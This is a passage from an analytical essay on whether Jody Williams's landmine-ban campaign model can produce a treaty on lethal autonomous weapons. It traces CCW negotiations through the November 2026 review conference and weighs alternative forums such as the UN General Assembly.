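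Some governments called a ban premature, saying the technology was so complex that they needed more time to understand it. Williams called this a diversion. Research continued while the diplomats talked, so delay benefited the countries developing the weapons, including some that had asked for more time. She also denied that the decision belonged to specialists, because whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill someone is a moral question on which engineers have no special authority. She wrote that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why nuclear weapons should be banned. The landmine campaign had similarly turned a military question into a humanitarian one.

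Engineers and soldiers can help decide exactly what to ban. Armies already use missile defences that can fire automatically, because people cannot react fast enough to a barrage. Crootof points out that nobody had agreed what separates such systems from the "fully" autonomous weapons that campaigners oppose. Williams answered this sort of objection in an interview with Mitra (2016), *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*. She said that negotiators settle the final definition only at the end, and that in the meantime it was enough to ask whether a person decides to fire.

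The landmine talks support Williams's view that negotiations can start before a definition is agreed, since delegates in Oslo were still arguing about the definition in the last weeks. But they all knew what a landmine was and roughly which of their own weapons they would have to destroy. Williams's working definition of autonomous weapons seems to cover automatic missile defences. When Mitra asked whether defensive use could be legitimate, she replied, "It would depend. How could one predict it now?" This was a sensible answer, but in giving it she conceded that some of the questions needed more work, which was a reason to negotiate carefully rather than to delay negotiations.

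The campaign's demand has since become more complicated. In 2025 the campaign asked for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons and ensure meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force.

### Can the CCW produce a ban?

In her April 2015 article, Williams still hoped that the CCW would act. She urged it to show the same leadership as in 1995, when it banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. Her hope is surprising, because she had watched the same convention fail to ban landmines in 1996. But the new talks had started quickly, with governments first meeting to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, only 13 months after the campaign's launch, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015). She was also writing for delegates in the middle of a meeting and had good reason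 to encourage them.

Human Rights Watch developed the comparison with lasers later that year in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates. Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She accepts that the laser ban has been a great success, since no state has ever used the weapons in armed conflict, but she attributes this to features that autonomous weapons lack. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States understood what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers for aiming or to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are a broad class with unique military uses, and violations would be hard to detect because autonomy is hidden inside the system. Of the dozen factors she considers favourable to a ban, only pressure from civil society clearly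 applied to autonomous weapons.

Crootof's list is not a strict test. Most armies already had landmines, which by her criteria made a ban less likely, but most states banned them anyway. Her comparison is still persuasive. The laser protocol shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance when no major power badly wants it, but it is weak evidence about a weapon that several major powers are developing. Human Rights Watch had replied that the revolutionary potential of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent. It does, but it also makes governments less willing to agree to one. Crootof preferred a new framework treaty that would regulate the weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

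By April 2016 Williams sounded much less hopeful about the CCW. She told Mitra that consensus "really means dictatorship by one" and that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had succeeded because their supporters left the UN forum. She said she could invite the world's governments to negotiate a treaty in her living room if her house were big enough. Yet she remained "guardedly optimistic" that the CCW would set up a formal group of experts. In her 2021 article she wrote that consensus would never deal meaningfully with autonomous weapons, and that unless the CCW changed dramatically, states would end up negotiating the treaty outside the UN.

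This largely returned to the lesson she had drawn from landmines. It also went further than her argument required, because the obstacle is the veto, not the UN itself. States had adopted the nuclear ban treaty at the UN by a vote. Her allies did not abandon Geneva. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still pressing CCW members to take decisive action at their review conference that November.

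Williams's last known statements on autonomous weapons date from the spring of 2021. Besides the Georgetown article, she gave an interview to the Faces of Peace initiative. Common Dreams (2021) dates the interview to March, and IPS republished it in April as *World Moving Towards a "Devastating Marriage" of Artificial Intelligence & Weapons* (2021). In it she named killer robots and the modernisation of nuclear weapons as the biggest threats to peace. She may have spoken about autonomous weapons since, but no statement from 2024 to 2026 has been found, although she was still campaigning against landmines in June 2025.

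Amnesty International said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). In 2015, Williams could argue that no army needed the weapons because no army had fielded them. Supporters of a treaty would now have to persuade some governments to give up weapons they already use.

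## Has the model worked for autonomous weapons, and is the comparison with landmines sound?

The CCW did set up the formal group of experts that Williams was hoping for in 2016. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) first met in 2017, after informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Nearly a decade later, CCW members still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

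In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons but added no obligations. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty at the CCW's review conference in December 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Two years later members gave the group a new task, to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair turned these elements into a draft called the rolling text and revised it from session to session.

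Russia used the rules of procedure as well as its veto. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless other members restricted observers, so the whole meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

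Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto, although its resolutions are not binding. In 2024 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 161 to 3 for talks in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, these talks were the first to include every state. By comparison, only 128 countries belong to the CCW.

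### The 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In March the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, said states would realistically miss this deadline. He also warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW's November review conference reached no agreement, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The group finished its work in September with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as "significantly watered down". By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Seventy of them were CCW members, more than half the total, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But they had endorsed versions from before the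 final session, where the United States and Russia weakened the text.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and producing a draft protocol before the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

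The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates again had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

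*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still contained an instruction to states to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

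Under the final decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. This is some progress from the 2023 mandate, because the group must now work on an instrument itself and not only on its elements. But the two most important issues are unchanged, since the instrument may still be either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and any member can still block it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), while Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

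Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Lex International, which publishes his newsletter, supports a treaty. Other accounts distinguish more between the two countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. Both countries still wanted to avoid committing to binding rules and did so.

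### Would 163 states join a separate process?

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference ended, the First Committee voted for negotiations by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The vote does not by itself show that the 163 governments were ready to make a treaty without those five.

The resolution was much more modest, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A government that disliked the idea of a treaty could vote for this at little risk, because "an instrument" might mean guidelines and the government could still use its veto later in Geneva. It would not have these protections in a stand-alone process.

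Several governments' behaviour in November supports this reading. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules at the review conference, Stanciuc reports, but none of the four had voted against the resolution. India had not voted against it either, though The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Lex International listed it among the main opponents of negotiations in September. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". The United States voted for the first of these annual resolutions, in 2023, without supporting a treaty.

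China's position is harder to determine. It did not vote against the October resolution, and the *Guardian* listed it among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that the CCW is "the most appropriate forum" and that it supports a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". In a 2022 paper to the CCW, China also described the weapons it considered unacceptable very narrowly, as fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched and able to learn beyond what people expected. Few generals would want such a weapon. China's support for a CCW protocol is therefore a poor guide to whether it would join talks elsewhere or accept limits on the drones it is building.

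Automated Decision Research, part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty in general. That is a better starting point than 163, but these states have not promised to leave the CCW either. They may not all be needed, since fifty governments were enough to start the Ottawa Process.

### The landmine steps compared

| Step in the model | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, to November 2026 | Has it happened? |
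|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | About 1,000 organisations in 60 countries by 1997 | More than 270 organisations in 2025 | Yes |
| Expertise | Surgeons, mine clearers and aid workers | AI researchers, lawyers and the Red Cross | Yes, but with less direct experience of harm |
| Friendly bloc | 17 governments at the last campaign lunch, 50 in Ottawa | Seven sponsors; 76 states ready to negotiate on the rolling text | Yes |
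| A state that sets a deadline | Canada, October 1996 | The seven proposed 2027, but the CCW did not adopt it | No |
| Exit from the consensus forum | The Ottawa Process, 1996–97 | No separate negotiations | No |

More governments are sympathetic now than when Canada acted, so a shortage of them does not explain the failure. The main difference is that Lloyd Axworthy announced his deadline without asking permission, while the seven asked the CCW to adopt theirs, and Russia could refuse.

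Axworthy had also decided where governments would meet next. The seven went to Geneva without an announced alternative, which probably weakened them. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. If one of them had already invited the others to a conference in 2027, they could have refused a bad mandate more easily.

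Governments have not tried the last two steps of Williams's model, so its supporters could say that it has not failed. But the model is supposed to explain how campaigners bring governments to take those steps. Axworthy's challenge came four years after landmine campaigners jointly called for a ban. Thirteen years after the launch of Stop Killer Robots, no government has issued a similar challenge, and none appeared to have offered to host separate talks by the end of November 2026. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. The Baltic, Finnish and Polish withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty have also made it harder for European governments to champion a treaty that Russia would ignore.

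### Does the model transfer?

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer foresaw much of this difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, published in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2021. They compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it was unlikely to succeed because it copied earlier successes too closely. They do not oppose regulation, but wanted the campaign to change its arguments, the kind of rule it sought and its choice of forum.

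Their most basic point is that autonomy is a function a weapon can have, whereas a landmine is an object that inspectors can count. A drone whose pilot chooses its targets may, after a software update, choose its own without looking any different.

But the Mine Ban Treaty also defines its weapon partly by function. A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off and illegal if a tripwire does. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) takes a similar approach, provisionally describing an autonomous weapon as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This solves much of the problem of definition. Verification is still harder than with landmines, because an inspector can see a tripwire but would need access to a drone's software, and perhaps to records of how its crew used it.

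Most supporters of a treaty have also stopped asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It recommended regulating the rest by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long, and by requiring human supervision. Under these rules, a navy could keep an automatic system that fires only at incoming missiles, but an army could not release a drone to hunt for soldiers. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that a "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which governments already agree.

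The approach suits Williams's model less well than a total ban, which is easy to explain and leaves little room for excuses. Rules about time, area and supervision depend more on commanders' judgement, which is what she disliked about the CCW's old protocol on landmines.

Rosert and Sauer's second objection was that the campaign had no victims to show. This was a disadvantage in 2013, but it matters less now. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and Løvold points to reports of civilian deaths there. Use still seems limited. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in conflict zones in some instances but had not been widely deployed.

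The new victims may not help the campaign as much as landmine survivors did. A mine injury is evidence against mines, but a drone wound looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Campaigners also cite Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran, where the militaries used AI to help find targets. Those strikes raise serious questions about how carefully people check a machine's suggestions, but if a person approved each attack, the strikes did not use the kind of autonomous weapons the treaty would cover.

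Military value is a harder problem. Most armies could replace landmines with other weapons, but autonomous drones can keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link to their pilots, and one person can launch many at once. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Governments would give up less under regulation than under a ban, which may be why Ukraine was among the states that the *Guardian* reported as open to a protocol, even though drones are essential to its war effort. But the countries with the most to gain from the weapons have so far resisted binding regulation too.

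The last objection is that a treaty cannot ban the software, because programs that recognise a car or steer around a building serve delivery firms as well as armies. A treaty could instead ban only certain uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by banning toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry or medicine. However, that convention has its own inspectors, and nearly every country has joined, including the United States, Russia and China. A stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start with neither advantage. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some of these weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A treaty could require its members to prosecute people who make them, as the Mine Ban Treaty does for mines, but enforcement would be difficult.

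### Other routes to a treaty

*An Agenda for Action*, a 2022 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, recommended two alternatives to the CCW. States could negotiate through an independent process, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions, or through one started by the General Assembly, as they did on the nuclear ban. Both allow decisions by vote. Bonnie Docherty, the Human Rights Watch adviser who worked on the study, told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The landmine and cluster munition treaties support her estimate, but neither shows how long it would take to negotiate a treaty that bans some weapons and regulates others.

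An independent process gives supporters more control, because the host can limit invitations to governments that accept the aim of the talks. It also needs a country willing to pay for the meetings and take the political blame. The General Assembly spreads the cost and the blame, and it admits every UN member. Its open membership would please governments outside the CCW, such as Egypt, whose delegates shouted at the conference chair on the last day over the exclusion of non-members. Opponents could also attend and try to delay the talks or weaken the text, but they could not veto it.

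The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, offers a compromise between the two forums. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, but joined the treaty in 2020. Governments could do the same with a text from Geneva if the expert group produces a good one by 2028. However, Russia and the United States might weaken the text first, as they did in September 2026, and then decline to join.

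### Whom would it bind?

Supporters of a stand-alone treaty expect it to set a standard even for countries that refuse to sign, through the same stigma, trade pressure and pressure from allies as the landmine ban. Opponents expect it to bind only the states whose participation matters least. None of the seven sponsors is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel voted against even asking the CCW to negotiate.

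The opponents are probably right about early membership. The earlier treaties influenced non-members less when the weapon mattered more to them, and autonomous drones already matter a great deal. A neighbour of Russia would also have to accept limits that Russia rejects, which the Baltic states were no longer willing to do with landmines. But a treaty could still restrain other countries, even if it did not slow the arms race between the largest powers. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread to dozens of armies and police forces that do not have them now, and many of those belong to countries that say they want binding rules.

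The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines over a treaty. Opponents of new law argue that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. Washington has added that autonomous weapons may be more precise, in which case a strict treaty could lead to more civilian deaths. It also objects to international control in principle. In 2025 it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, calling it a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia told the First Committee in October 2025 that it wanted a stronger CCW and welcomed the expert group's work, according to a UN transcript.

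The claim about precision is worth taking seriously, but rules that regulate some weapons without banning them would still allow more precise ones. The argument that existing law is enough is weaker, because the ICRC, the body most closely associated with that law, thinks new rules are needed.

The best argument for guidelines is that the countries with the weapons might accept them, but recent experience is discouraging. The United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, but the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security. More than 60 countries endorsed a set of principles at a 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participants signed, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A great power can accept guidelines more easily than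 a treaty, but it can also abandon them more easily. If states took the five years that the United States requested in November, armies could be using autonomous weapons widely before the guidelines existed.
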